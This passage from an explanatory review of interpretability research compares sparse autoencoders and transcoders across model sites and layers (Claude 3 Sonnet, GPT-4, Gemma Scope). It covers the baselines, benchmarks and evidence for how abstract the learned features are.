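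The authors drew a different lesson from the example at the time. They wanted to understand MLP layers as components, so they preferred superposition inside the MLP to superposition shared between the MLP and the stream. The Sonnet paper aimed to find out whether dictionary learning works on a production model at all. The residual stream is attractive for that because it combines the work of many layers, even though it hides which layer did what. The paper's authors still wanted dictionaries that describe what each MLP computes, and they saw cross-layer superposition as a particular obstacle to building them. They write that using the stream helps "in theory" and that they expect it to suffer less from this problem, but they base this on the architecture and not on a measurement.

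### Why the middle layer?

Templeton and colleagues cite three earlier pieces of Anthropic's work to support their expectation of abstract features. One is the study of the eight-layer model. Anthropic reported that features in its final layer resembled those of the one-layer transformer. They fired in simple situations, often on single tokens, and predicted plausible next tokens. Earlier layers had features that were more abstract, such as one for text with strong negative emotions. The researchers had the impression that layers 4 to 6 had the most high-level features, but they had not counted carefully and had mostly looked for features that might matter for safety. The examples end at layer 7, which suggests that the numbering starts from zero and that layers 4 to 6 would be the fifth to seventh of eight, somewhat past the middle.

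The two other sources are a 2022 paper, which found that interpretable neurons in the middle layers of large models tend to respond to more abstract things than those near either end, and a video of rough early observations on neurons in a 40-layer model. All three sources are about MLPs, so the authors were assuming that the same pattern holds in the residual stream. It may well hold there, but it doesn't have to, because the stream in the middle of a model also carries the token embedding and whatever the first layers wrote about individual words, unless some layer has removed it.

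Yun and colleagues had more direct evidence for the general idea that abstraction takes several layers to develop. Most of their directions that were strongest after layer 6 of BERT responded to patterns across phrases and sentences, or to something even more abstract, while those that peaked early usually picked out one meaning of one word. One direction responds to a measurement followed by its conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)", but only at layer 8. At layers 4 and 6, it responds to parts of that pattern, such as brackets and numbers. However, BERT is much smaller than Sonnet and learns to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text.

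A single layer can also be the wrong one for a particular question. When Templeton and colleagues looked for the features that mattered most to an answer, they sometimes found only features closely tied to the input or the output. They suspected that in those cases the model did the relevant computation before or after the middle layer, and their early results from other layers supported this.

The preference for middle layers has lasted. *Chessformer* (2026), a study of transformers that play chess, calls choosing them common practice for both SAEs and transcoders (dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input). The paper's reason is that representations at medium depth are often the most interpretable. This claim differs slightly from the one about abstraction, since the single-token features of a final layer can be very easy to interpret.

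### OpenAI's choice for GPT-4

OpenAI also chose the residual stream, but at a later layer. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, three quarters of the way through. They wanted a layer near the end that should contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token.

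The two teams agree that the last layers are a poor place to look for features, since so much there concerns the next token, but they differ on the remaining layers. A later layer has received contributions from more of the model, so it should miss fewer features spread across layers. It is also closer to the output. Since the two teams used different models and different kinds of SAE, their results cannot show which layer is better.

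The larger difference between their dictionaries probably comes from training methods rather than the layer. Only 7 percent of the 16 million latents for GPT-4 were dead, compared with 65 percent for the largest Sonnet dictionary by the same test. Gao and colleagues attribute the low share to starting training with the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that makes dead latents help reconstruct what the live ones miss. Without such measures, up to 90 percent of latents died in their tests.

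Dictionaries take less compute to train on the residual stream than on MLP neurons, but their errors do more harm to the model's predictions. GPT-4 is also the clearest example of this harm. Its dictionary scores 98.2 percent on loss recovered, the usual measure, yet when the reconstruction replaces the entire stream, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The score is so high mainly because it is measured against deleting the stream, which does a great deal of damage.

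### Every layer and several sites

A dictionary at one layer can show which features are present there, but not how the model builds them or what it does with them next. Lieberum and colleagues built Gemma Scope mainly to help researchers trace these steps, which is called circuit analysis. It covers the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. They observed that work on modern models had usually covered only the residual stream at a single layer. Adding dictionaries on the attention and MLP outputs lets researchers investigate which part of which layer wrote a feature into the stream, and so recover some of the information hidden when those outputs are summed.

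For such coverage, the team used more than a fifth as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. The team notes that many of these latents probably overlap. This is expected in the residual stream because each layer passes on most of what it receives, so separate dictionaries have to learn the same directions again. Yun and colleagues avoided that duplication by using one dictionary for all layers, but this treats the layers as if they shared a single set of directions.

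The Gemma Scope team still prioritized the residual stream when their budget was tight. They trained their widest dictionaries, with about a million latents, only on the residual stream, at three layers of Gemma 2 2B and three of Gemma 2 9B. For Gemma 2 27B, they trained no dictionaries on attention or MLP outputs.

Google DeepMind (2025) released the successor, Gemma Scope 2, on 19 December 2025. It includes SAEs for the same three sites in every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Again, the million-latent SAEs are only for the residual stream, now at four depths between 25 and 85 percent of the way through the model. McDougall and colleagues also added transcoders in every layer and several kinds of dictionary that span layers. One of their motives was cross-layer superposition. If a feature is distributed over several layers, a separate SAE for each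 layer can give an incomplete picture.

| Dictionaries | Model | Sites | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream | Middle |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residual stream | Five sixths of the way |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | All |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B | Residual stream | 10, 22 and 34 |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream | 19 |
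| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | The same three sites, plus transcoders | All |

The 2025 dictionary from Goodfire, an interpretability company, has 65,536 latents. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used it for experiments with Llama, so the single-layer approach remained in use after larger collections became available.

Work in 2025 and 2026 also moved towards transcoders. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained them on MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 131,072 latents each. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used existing collections for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3, and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Transcoders are used to explain the MLP, as earlier dictionaries trained on neurons were, but they need fewer weights because they read and predict vectors only as wide as the residual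 stream. With 131,072 latents, each Llama 3.1 8B Instruct transcoder has about 1.1 billion weights. An SAE with the same number of latents would need about four times as many to reconstruct the neurons of an MLP four times as wide as the stream.

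## With no neurons at the site, what should residual features be compared with?

An interpretability score is hard to interpret without a comparison, because the scoring method may give high scores too easily or the text may be easy to describe. In the one-layer study, neurons were the obvious comparison, since features and neurons described the same vector. The residual stream has no neurons, and there is no particular reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful. Researchers have instead compared residual features with neurons from earlier layers, with other directions in the stream, with features of untrained networks, and with classifiers trained on labelled examples.

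### Are the coordinates really arbitrary?

Elhage and colleagues (2023) studied privileged bases in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream 1,280 wide. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates sometimes took values above 6 or below −6. This is hard to explain if features point in random directions. Each coordinate of a random direction is about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 3 percent, of its length, so a single feature would need a strength of about 215 to push one coordinate to 6.

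The researchers also used a test that needs no threshold. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{average of } (r_i - \bar r)^4}{\left(\text{average of } (r_i - \bar r)^2\right)^2}$$

If the features have random directions, the entries of one token's vector should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Replacing 40 of 1,280 such entries with values six times the usual size raises the kurtosis to about 10. The kurtosis of the model's vectors was far above 3, but a random rotation of the same vectors reduced it to almost exactly 3.

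The cause seems to lie in training. Making the normalisation independent of the axes did not remove the outliers. Rotating the trained model hardly affected its loss, so the model does not need these particular axes. The researchers mainly suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, supports this with evidence that small models trained with plain gradient descent did not develop a privileged basis.

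A few residual coordinates have unusually large values, but that does not make them meaningful. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that residual coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions.

### Neurons from earlier layers

Templeton and colleagues compared their Sonnet features with MLP neurons. The residual stream contains the output of every earlier MLP, so the dictionary might have rediscovered individual neurons, which anyone could have inspected without training an SAE. For a random subset of features in the dictionary with about a million latents, they computed the correlation with every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82 percent of these features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also inspected a random set of features and found almost no resemblance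 in meaning between the features and their best-matching neurons.

This shows that most of the features are not copies of single neurons. It does not show that the neurons are uninformative, because a low correlation can arise in at least three other ways:

- **Many neurons may contribute.** If a feature's activation is the sum of $n$ independent, equally strong neurons, its correlation with each is $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 12 neurons that is 0.29, even if every one of them is easy to interpret.
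- **A neuron may be broader than the feature.** Suppose a neuron fires for all bridges, on 1 percent of tokens, and a feature fires for one famous bridge, on 0.01 percent. If both are simply on or off, their correlation is about 0.1.
- **The neuron may have fired on another token.** An attention head can copy information forward, but the correlation only compares activity at the same position.

The team also compared the interpretability of the two groups by inspecting 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand, and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. They repeated the automated test from the one-layer study on 100 of each, using Claude 3 Opus instead of Claude 2, and the features scored significantly higher on average. The features also scored higher than neurons from the previous layer on a four-point scale of how closely the activating text matched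 the explanation.

These ratings compare features, which are directions in the residual stream, with single neurons. The stream at that point is a sum of outputs from half the model, and each neuron contributes only one term. A neuron that makes no sense alone may make sense together with others, and the stream also contains the token embedding and the outputs of attention heads, which no MLP neuron represents. The ratings therefore support the claim that a random feature is easier to explain than a random neuron, at least with the methods of 2024. Nobody rated a dictionary trained on Sonnet's neurons, so the ratings do not show that the residual stream is a better site for dictionary learning than the MLP.

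In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another problem with random sampling. An average over latents gives a rare latent as much weight as one that is active all the time. Suppose a dictionary has a million latents, and 100 uninterpretable ones each fire on half of all tokens. An average of 50 of them would be active on each token, but a random sample of 100 latents would have only about a 1 percent chance of including any of them. The team recommends also reporting scores weighted by how often each latent fires.

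### Other directions in the same stream

Cunningham and colleagues compared different ways of choosing directions within the residual stream. Besides coordinates and random directions, they tried two standard statistical methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions at right angles that capture as much variance as possible. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible, which favours the kind of heavy-tailed activations that sparse features produce.

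They ran a similar automated test on 150 directions from each method, with GPT-4 writing the explanations and GPT-3.5 making the predictions. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Dictionary features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers of a six-layer Pythia model, but only about the same as ICA in layer 4, and hardly better than the alternatives in the last layer. The researchers note that late features may be harder to explain from input text alone, because they often concern the next token.

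Even the good scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The third feature, which scored 0.55, responds to the letter W and words beginning with it.

This comparison is fairer than the one with neurons because every method describes the same vectors. But PCA and ICA cannot return more directions than the stream has dimensions, so they cannot recover all the features if the stream has more features than dimensions. The number of directions does not explain the difference in scores, however, because dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. ICA converges slowly, so the researchers ran it on only about four million vectors, which also put it at a disadvantage.

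A separate experiment tested whether the directions affect the model's predictions. In a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should predict "Bob". The researchers ran a larger Pythia model on a version with Bob's name replaced by another, recorded the latents, and copied their values into the run on the original sentence, a few latents at a time. They measured how close the predictions came to those for the altered sentence. Reaching a given similarity required replacing fewer dictionary features than principal components, and it changed the residual stream less. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have these advantages over PCA, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. The experiment covers only one simple task and compares dictionary learning only with PCA.

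### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues ran a control on the residual stream similar to the one-layer study's scrambled model. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. One version had the weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including the token embeddings or leaving them as trained. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, even if the token had appeared before.

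A Llama model wrote explanations for 100 latents per dictionary, then judged whether highlighted tokens in new text fitted those explanations. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised scores were further apart in the smallest models.

Consistent embeddings may be enough to produce this result. If an embedding is already a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$ with few non-zero entries in $z$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sum of different directions but just as sparse. The residual stream also carries the original embedding past every layer, so a dictionary can find latents for individual words even if no layer does anything useful. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can also make their inputs sparser, but did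 not settle which effect matters more.

A better test might look at what the latents respond to. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, while in the randomised ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had good explanations. Entropy is an imperfect measure of abstraction, since an incoherent latent can also have high entropy, but combining it with the explanation score shows a difference that the score alone does not.

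The comparison shows that a good average score is not evidence of learned computation. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't make features from trained models trivial. The test on output tokens, which did separate real features from scrambled ones in the one-layer study, is harder to use in the middle of a deep model.

### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

To test whether a particular concept is present in a model's activations, engineers usually train a linear probe on labelled examples. The probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the entries in an activation vector. It can learn any direction, so it works without a privileged basis. The usual penalty on the length of the weight vector does not favour any axes, since rotation leaves lengths unchanged.

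In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared such probes with classifiers built on SAE latents. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players, and used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a classifier on those alone. They hoped that a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

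To imitate a practitioner's choice, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier and selected the best one for each task on validation data. They then added SAE classifiers to the options and checked whether accuracy on unseen test data improved. With plentiful data, they selected an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance if it does better on validation data than on new data. SAE classifiers also gave no average benefit when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did not beat ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

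They often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On French translations the score fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE features. It took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, and for comparison took the highest value of each residual coordinate. The second step is a weak baseline precisely because the coordinates have no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues replaced it with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

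| SAE classifier uses | Ordinary classifier uses | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest activation in the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token or learned attention, whichever is better | 8.7% |

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

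Smith and colleagues reached a similar result on a safety task, detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on requests disguised with some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful. A linear probe scored 0.999 out of 1 on the test set with new jailbreaks. No single latent matched the probe, even on the training data. Classifiers using about 20 latents did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

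Part of the problem was that the dictionary had lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original stream, the probe's score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new test set. The other possible explanations are harder to separate. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The dictionary may also contain latents for misleading cues alongside the useful ones. In hindsight, the team was unsure whether even a perfect dictionary should beat a linear probe on this task.

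Comparing a dictionary with probes shows whether it is the best available tool for detecting a known concept, and on this evidence it usually is not. Google DeepMind's team cited these results, along with others on unlearning and steering, when it gave basic SAE research a lower priority. It did not abandon the method, and later released Gemma Scope 2.

### Finding what nobody has labelled

Supporters of SAEs reply that detecting known concepts is the wrong test. A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought of and collected examples for, while a dictionary produces candidate features without labeled examples. This matters most for safety, where the important feature may be one that nobody expects.

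In the DeepMind project, for example, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The team then realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions, and corrected the data before training the final probes. They doubt that they would have noticed this with probes alone, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect performance.

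Kantamneni and colleagues also found a flawed dataset this way. A latent for punctuation distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's because the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop. But they made the same discovery with an ordinary probe, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly. They concede that a probe gives only one direction, while a dictionary can separate several independent cues.

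Their strongest result for SAEs involved a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A quarter of the labels were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a classifier based on a single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. The latent was learned without labels, so the mistakes could not distort what it responded to. Even so, logistic regression could also identify many of the suspicious labels.

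These cases all began with a labelled dataset, so they do not test the supporters' main claim. A direct test would start with no labels and compare an SAE with another unsupervised method, such as ICA or clustering, on how many important and unexpected features each helps people find.

### Benchmarks

The suite *SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, combines eight kinds of test:

| Test | What it measures |
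|---|---|
| Core metrics | Sparsity and accuracy of reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's explanation predicts when a latent fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent stays silent where a more specific one fires |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact about something and leave others alone |
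| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes chosen knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting latents stops a classifier relying on an unwanted cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting a concept's latents affects only the classifier for that concept |

The project's dictionaries include a set for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. This set allows a fair comparison of SAE designs because the site stays the same, but it cannot show whether the residual stream was the right site.

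In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well a partly random dictionary would do on tests of this kind. They used the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and also checked a later layer and Llama 3 8B. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds.

| Test | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
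|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Recognising a concept from one latent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Reconstruction and editing tests distinguish trained directions from random ones, but the probing test barely does, because with tens of thousands of latents, at least one will often match a concept by chance.

The paper's most striking results come from a milder restriction, in which decoder directions start out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. These dictionaries scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries, and matched or beat the fully trained ones on RAVEL. But this restriction still leaves a lot of freedom, because a direction at the 0.8 limit can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting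 point. The result shows that good scores do not require precisely learned directions, but not that random directions are just as good.

Reconstruction scores can also mislead, as Korznikov and colleagues found in a test on artificial data. Each vector had 100 dimensions and was a sum of features drawn from a set of 3,200, some common and some very rare. Four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them each recovered less than a tenth of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Because the features occurred independently, unlike those in real text, the team also tested SAEs on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso whose artificial features are correlated.

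## Did the change of site make features more abstract?

A feature can be easy to explain without being abstract. A feature that fires on the word "the" and one that fires on mistakes in computer code are both easy to explain, but only the second responds to a meaning that can take many different forms. Templeton and colleagues found abstract features of this kind in the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. The one-layer study of MLP neurons has nothing comparable, and the change of site is one possible explanation.

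### From nouns after "the" to errors in code

Templeton and colleagues contrast the features of a one-layer model with those of Sonnet. Their one-layer example is a typical token-in-context feature, which predicts biology nouns after "the" in a biology text. In Sonnet, they looked for features that fire on computer code, because one can say precisely what is correct in code.

One latent from their smallest dictionary fires on a Python function in which someone has misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". The researchers then varied the text to find out what the latent responds to:

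| Text | Does the latent fire? |
|---|---|
| The same misspelled variable in C or Scheme | Yes |
| "turn rihgt" in walking directions written in English | No |
| Division by zero in Python | Yes |
| A Python function told to repeat a message −1 times | Yes |

The feature also fires on array overflows, writes to a null pointer and code asserting that 1 equals 2, so it is neither specific to Python nor a general typo detector. The researchers conclude that it represents a broad variety of code errors, though probably not all, and suspect that Sonnet has many other features for particular kinds of error.

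Another latent fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires on "bar" if bar's definition adds two arguments, but not if it multiplies them. The latent fires on "bar" even when bar does nothing except call another function, foo, that adds, but not when the function it calls multiplies.

The best-known example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. This latent had a higher average activation than any other latent on every sentence. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary learned only from text. The Arabic-script feature of the one-layer model, by contrast, fires on a script regardless of what the text is about.

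### Scoring without a program

Bricken and colleagues could test their Arabic feature with a short program because Arabic script is a set of characters. No set of characters picks out mistakes in code, or one bridge in several languages. Templeton and colleagues therefore asked a language model, Claude 3 Opus, to compare each feature's description with the text that activated it:

| Score | How the description relates to the text |
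|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the activating words |
| 2 | Loosely related to the activating words, or related to the text around them |
| 3 | Clearly identifies the activating words |

Claude rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which the researchers chose because they were easy to describe. The strongest activations all fitted the feature's description well, but weaker ones fitted less well. For instance, the bridge feature responds weakly to other landmarks in San Francisco.

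The rubric measures specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the feature fires, but not sensitivity, which is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. The one-layer study measured both, because its program labelled every token whether or not the feature was active.

Because of this gap, a description can be more abstract than the feature and still get full marks. For example, if a latent fired only on misspelled variable names and someone described it as "errors in code", every activation would score 3, even though the latent ignores division by zero. The handmade tests of the code-error feature are better evidence of its abstraction than any rubric score, because they include errors of quite different kinds.

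Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure at scale, because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias and because a feature may represent something narrower than its top examples suggest. They expect the problem to get worse as features become more abstract and offer the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check.

A program can still identify where a latent should fire after a change of site, as Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) showed in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries on the concatenated outputs of the attention heads. One latent, from a two-layer model, helps to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "blackboard" has appeared and "black" comes up again, the latent fires on the second "black" and promotes "board". A program can find all such cases, so the team could measure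 sensitivity too. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases that the program flagged but where the latent did not fire. They checked each one by hand and judged that "board" was not the right prediction, often because a stronger pattern in the text pointed to another word.

### Everything else that changed

Between the two Anthropic studies, the site was only one of many differences:

| | One-layer study | Sonnet study |
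|---|---|---|
| Site | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
| Depth of the model | One layer | Many layers (number unpublished) |
| Position of the site | Just before the output | Halfway through |
| Size of the model | 512 neurons in total | Production model (size unpublished) |
| Training of the model | The Pile | Undisclosed data, then fine-tuning |
| Latents in the dictionary | 512 to 131,072 | About 1 to 34 million |
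| Main test of specificity | A program that labels characters | Ratings by Claude 3 Opus |
| Choice of examples | Easy to define by characters | Partly a search for sophisticated features |

The two studies differ in eight ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference made the features more abstract. The difference in the last row alone would have widened the gap in abstraction, because the best-known examples come from opposite ends of the range from concrete to abstract.

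Some of the difference clearly comes from the model. For a feature to fire on "bar" when bar calls foo and foo adds, the model must first determine what foo does and then connect that with bar. A one-layer model has only one attention layer, so it can carry the word "foo" forward to "bar" but can't then look up foo's definition. At best it could detect a plus sign somewhere earlier in the text. No dictionary trained on such a model could contain a real equivalent of the addition feature, whether it was trained on the neurons or on the residual stream.

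Anthropic's dictionaries for an eight-layer model, still trained on MLP activations, seemed to have more abstract features in earlier layers than in the last. This was only an informal impression, but it suggests that using a deeper model and an earlier layer can be enough to find abstract features without a change of site.

### From the first layer to the last

Studies of different layers within one model hold most of these factors fixed. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measure how much of the preceding text affects a latent. They take a token on which the latent fires and calculate how much its activation $z$ would change if the embedding $x_t$ of each token up to that point changed slightly. They then convert these influences into shares $p_t$ that add up to one, and compute the entropy of the shares:

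$$p_t = \frac{\lVert \partial z / \partial x_t \rVert^2}{\sum_{s} \lVert \partial z / \partial x_s \rVert^2} \qquad\qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

With the usual 128 tokens, $H$ ranges from zero bits, if only one token matters, to seven bits, if all matter equally. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a latent for the name Robert scores about 1 bit, one for relative clauses scores about 3, and one for expressions of uncertainty scores about 5.

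The average rises through the first half of Gemma 2 2B and levels off at around layers 13 to 16 of 26. It follows the same pattern in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Templeton and colleagues' choice of the middle layer therefore looks sensible by this measure, at least if Sonnet resembles these smaller models. The measure rises in broadly the same way when computed on the whole residual vector without a dictionary, so the trend seems to come from the model rather than the SAEs. Heap and colleagues also found that token entropy rose with depth in trained Pythia models.

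How much context a latent reads is an imperfect measure of how abstract it is. Two latents in the same layer of Gemma both respond to conditional language, according to their automatic descriptions, but one has an entropy of 1.4 bits and the other 5.1. In a more direct test, Lin and colleagues took latents that fire more often on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and inserted the words most associated with each latent into unrelated passages. Some latents fired on the words alone and others did not. In a random pair with one of each, the latent that did not fire had the higher entropy 73 to 84 percent of the time. Entropy was less closely linked to whether a latent still fires after a paraphrase, with a correlation of 0.27.

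Attention outputs show a similar rise. For each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten latents that depended on it most. In layers 0 to 3, these latents were mainly about syntax, and many responded to single tokens or pairs of tokens. They became more complex through layers 4 to 9, where some responded to phrases that give reasons. In the last layer, most were about grammar again. This is consistent with the plateau that Lin and colleagues found, because a late latent can use a lot of context to predict one ordinary word.

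The evidence from attention outputs is qualitative, and the features became harder to interpret and more abstract in later layers. The team judged 29 of 30 random latents interpretable in layer 0, but only 18 of 30 in layer 8. Still, abstraction increases between the early and middle layers at more than one site, which would be surprising if the residual stream were the main cause.

### Different sites in the same layer

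Few studies vary the site while keeping the layer fixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied its method to both the residual stream and the MLPs, but compared them on dead latents and ease of explanation, not abstraction.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, came closer. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" can mean where astronauts walk or a gap between teeth. For each sentence, they recorded which latent was most active on the word. Ideally, the latent would be the same when the meanings match and different when they differ.

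The two main measures are specificity and the F1 score. Specificity here is the share of different-meaning pairs for which the strongest latents also differ. The F1 score rises when a dictionary uses the same latent for matching meanings and falls when it does so for different ones. In layer 4 of GPT-2 small, dictionaries on the residual stream and the MLP output had higher F1 scores but much lower specificity than one on the attention output.

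The paper takes this as a sign that attention helps to distinguish word senses. That is plausible, since attention brings in the context, but specificity is weak evidence for it. As the paper points out, a dictionary that picked its strongest latent at random would almost never pick the same one twice, so its specificity would be close to 100 percent and its F1 score close to zero. The attention dictionary's results partly fit this pattern.

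This experiment has further limits as evidence about the move from MLP neurons to the residual stream. Its MLP dictionary used the layer's output, not the neurons. It also compared the sites only in layer 4, but specificity in the same study did not begin to improve until around layer 6, so a difference between sites might appear only in layers where the model has already separated the meanings. Telling two senses of "space" apart also requires much less abstraction than recognising a bug in three programming languages.

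### Latents that still follow tokens

The public dictionaries that Minegishi and colleagues tested suggest that residual features are not generally as abstract as the examples from Sonnet. In a dictionary for GPT-2 small, the strongest latent was the same in 94 percent of the pairs with matching meanings. The dictionary's accuracy of 66 percent implies that this was also true of about 62 percent of the pairs with different meanings. For a dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the two figures were 74 and about 70 percent, so the strongest latent hardly depended on the meaning. Other active latents may have carried the distinction, but the test compared only the strongest ones.

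Training on the residual stream particularly encourages a dictionary to learn tokens, because the stream also carries their embeddings. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, compared residual vectors from full passages with the vectors that the same tokens produce on their own, and found them very similar in every layer and model they examined. Because some tokens are far more common than others, an SAE can reduce its average error considerably by learning the usual vectors for common tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that in a widely used set of residual dictionaries for GPT-2 small, 35 to 45 percent of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70 percent common pairs.

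Unlike the residual stream, an MLP's output has no built-in copy of the token embedding, although the MLP may well respond to the current token. Moving to the residual stream could therefore make a dictionary's features less abstract on average, even if it also lets the dictionary find abstract features that several layers build together.

Dooms and Wilhelm propose to handle the tokens separately. Their decoder adds a stored vector $v_t$ for the current token $t$:

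$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d + v_t$$

The latents then only have to explain how the activation differs from what is usual for that token. In a blind test, the authors rated 20 latents per dictionary from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one SAE design and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. The authors stress that the samples are small, but the model and layer were the same throughout, so at least some of the token latents seem to result from how SAEs are trained.

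Estimates of how many latents follow tokens depend heavily on the definition. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted latents whose strongest activations belong almost entirely to one complete word and its variants. They found 364 among the 294,912 latents in GPT-2 small's dictionaries, or 0.12 percent, and 91 percent of those 364 were in layer 0. Looser thresholds that also admitted fragments of words raised the count to 7,171, or 2.4 percent. Dooms and Wilhelm's figure is much higher because they ask whether a token on its own can activate a latent, so they include latents shared by ten related words, which Cho and colleagues exclude.

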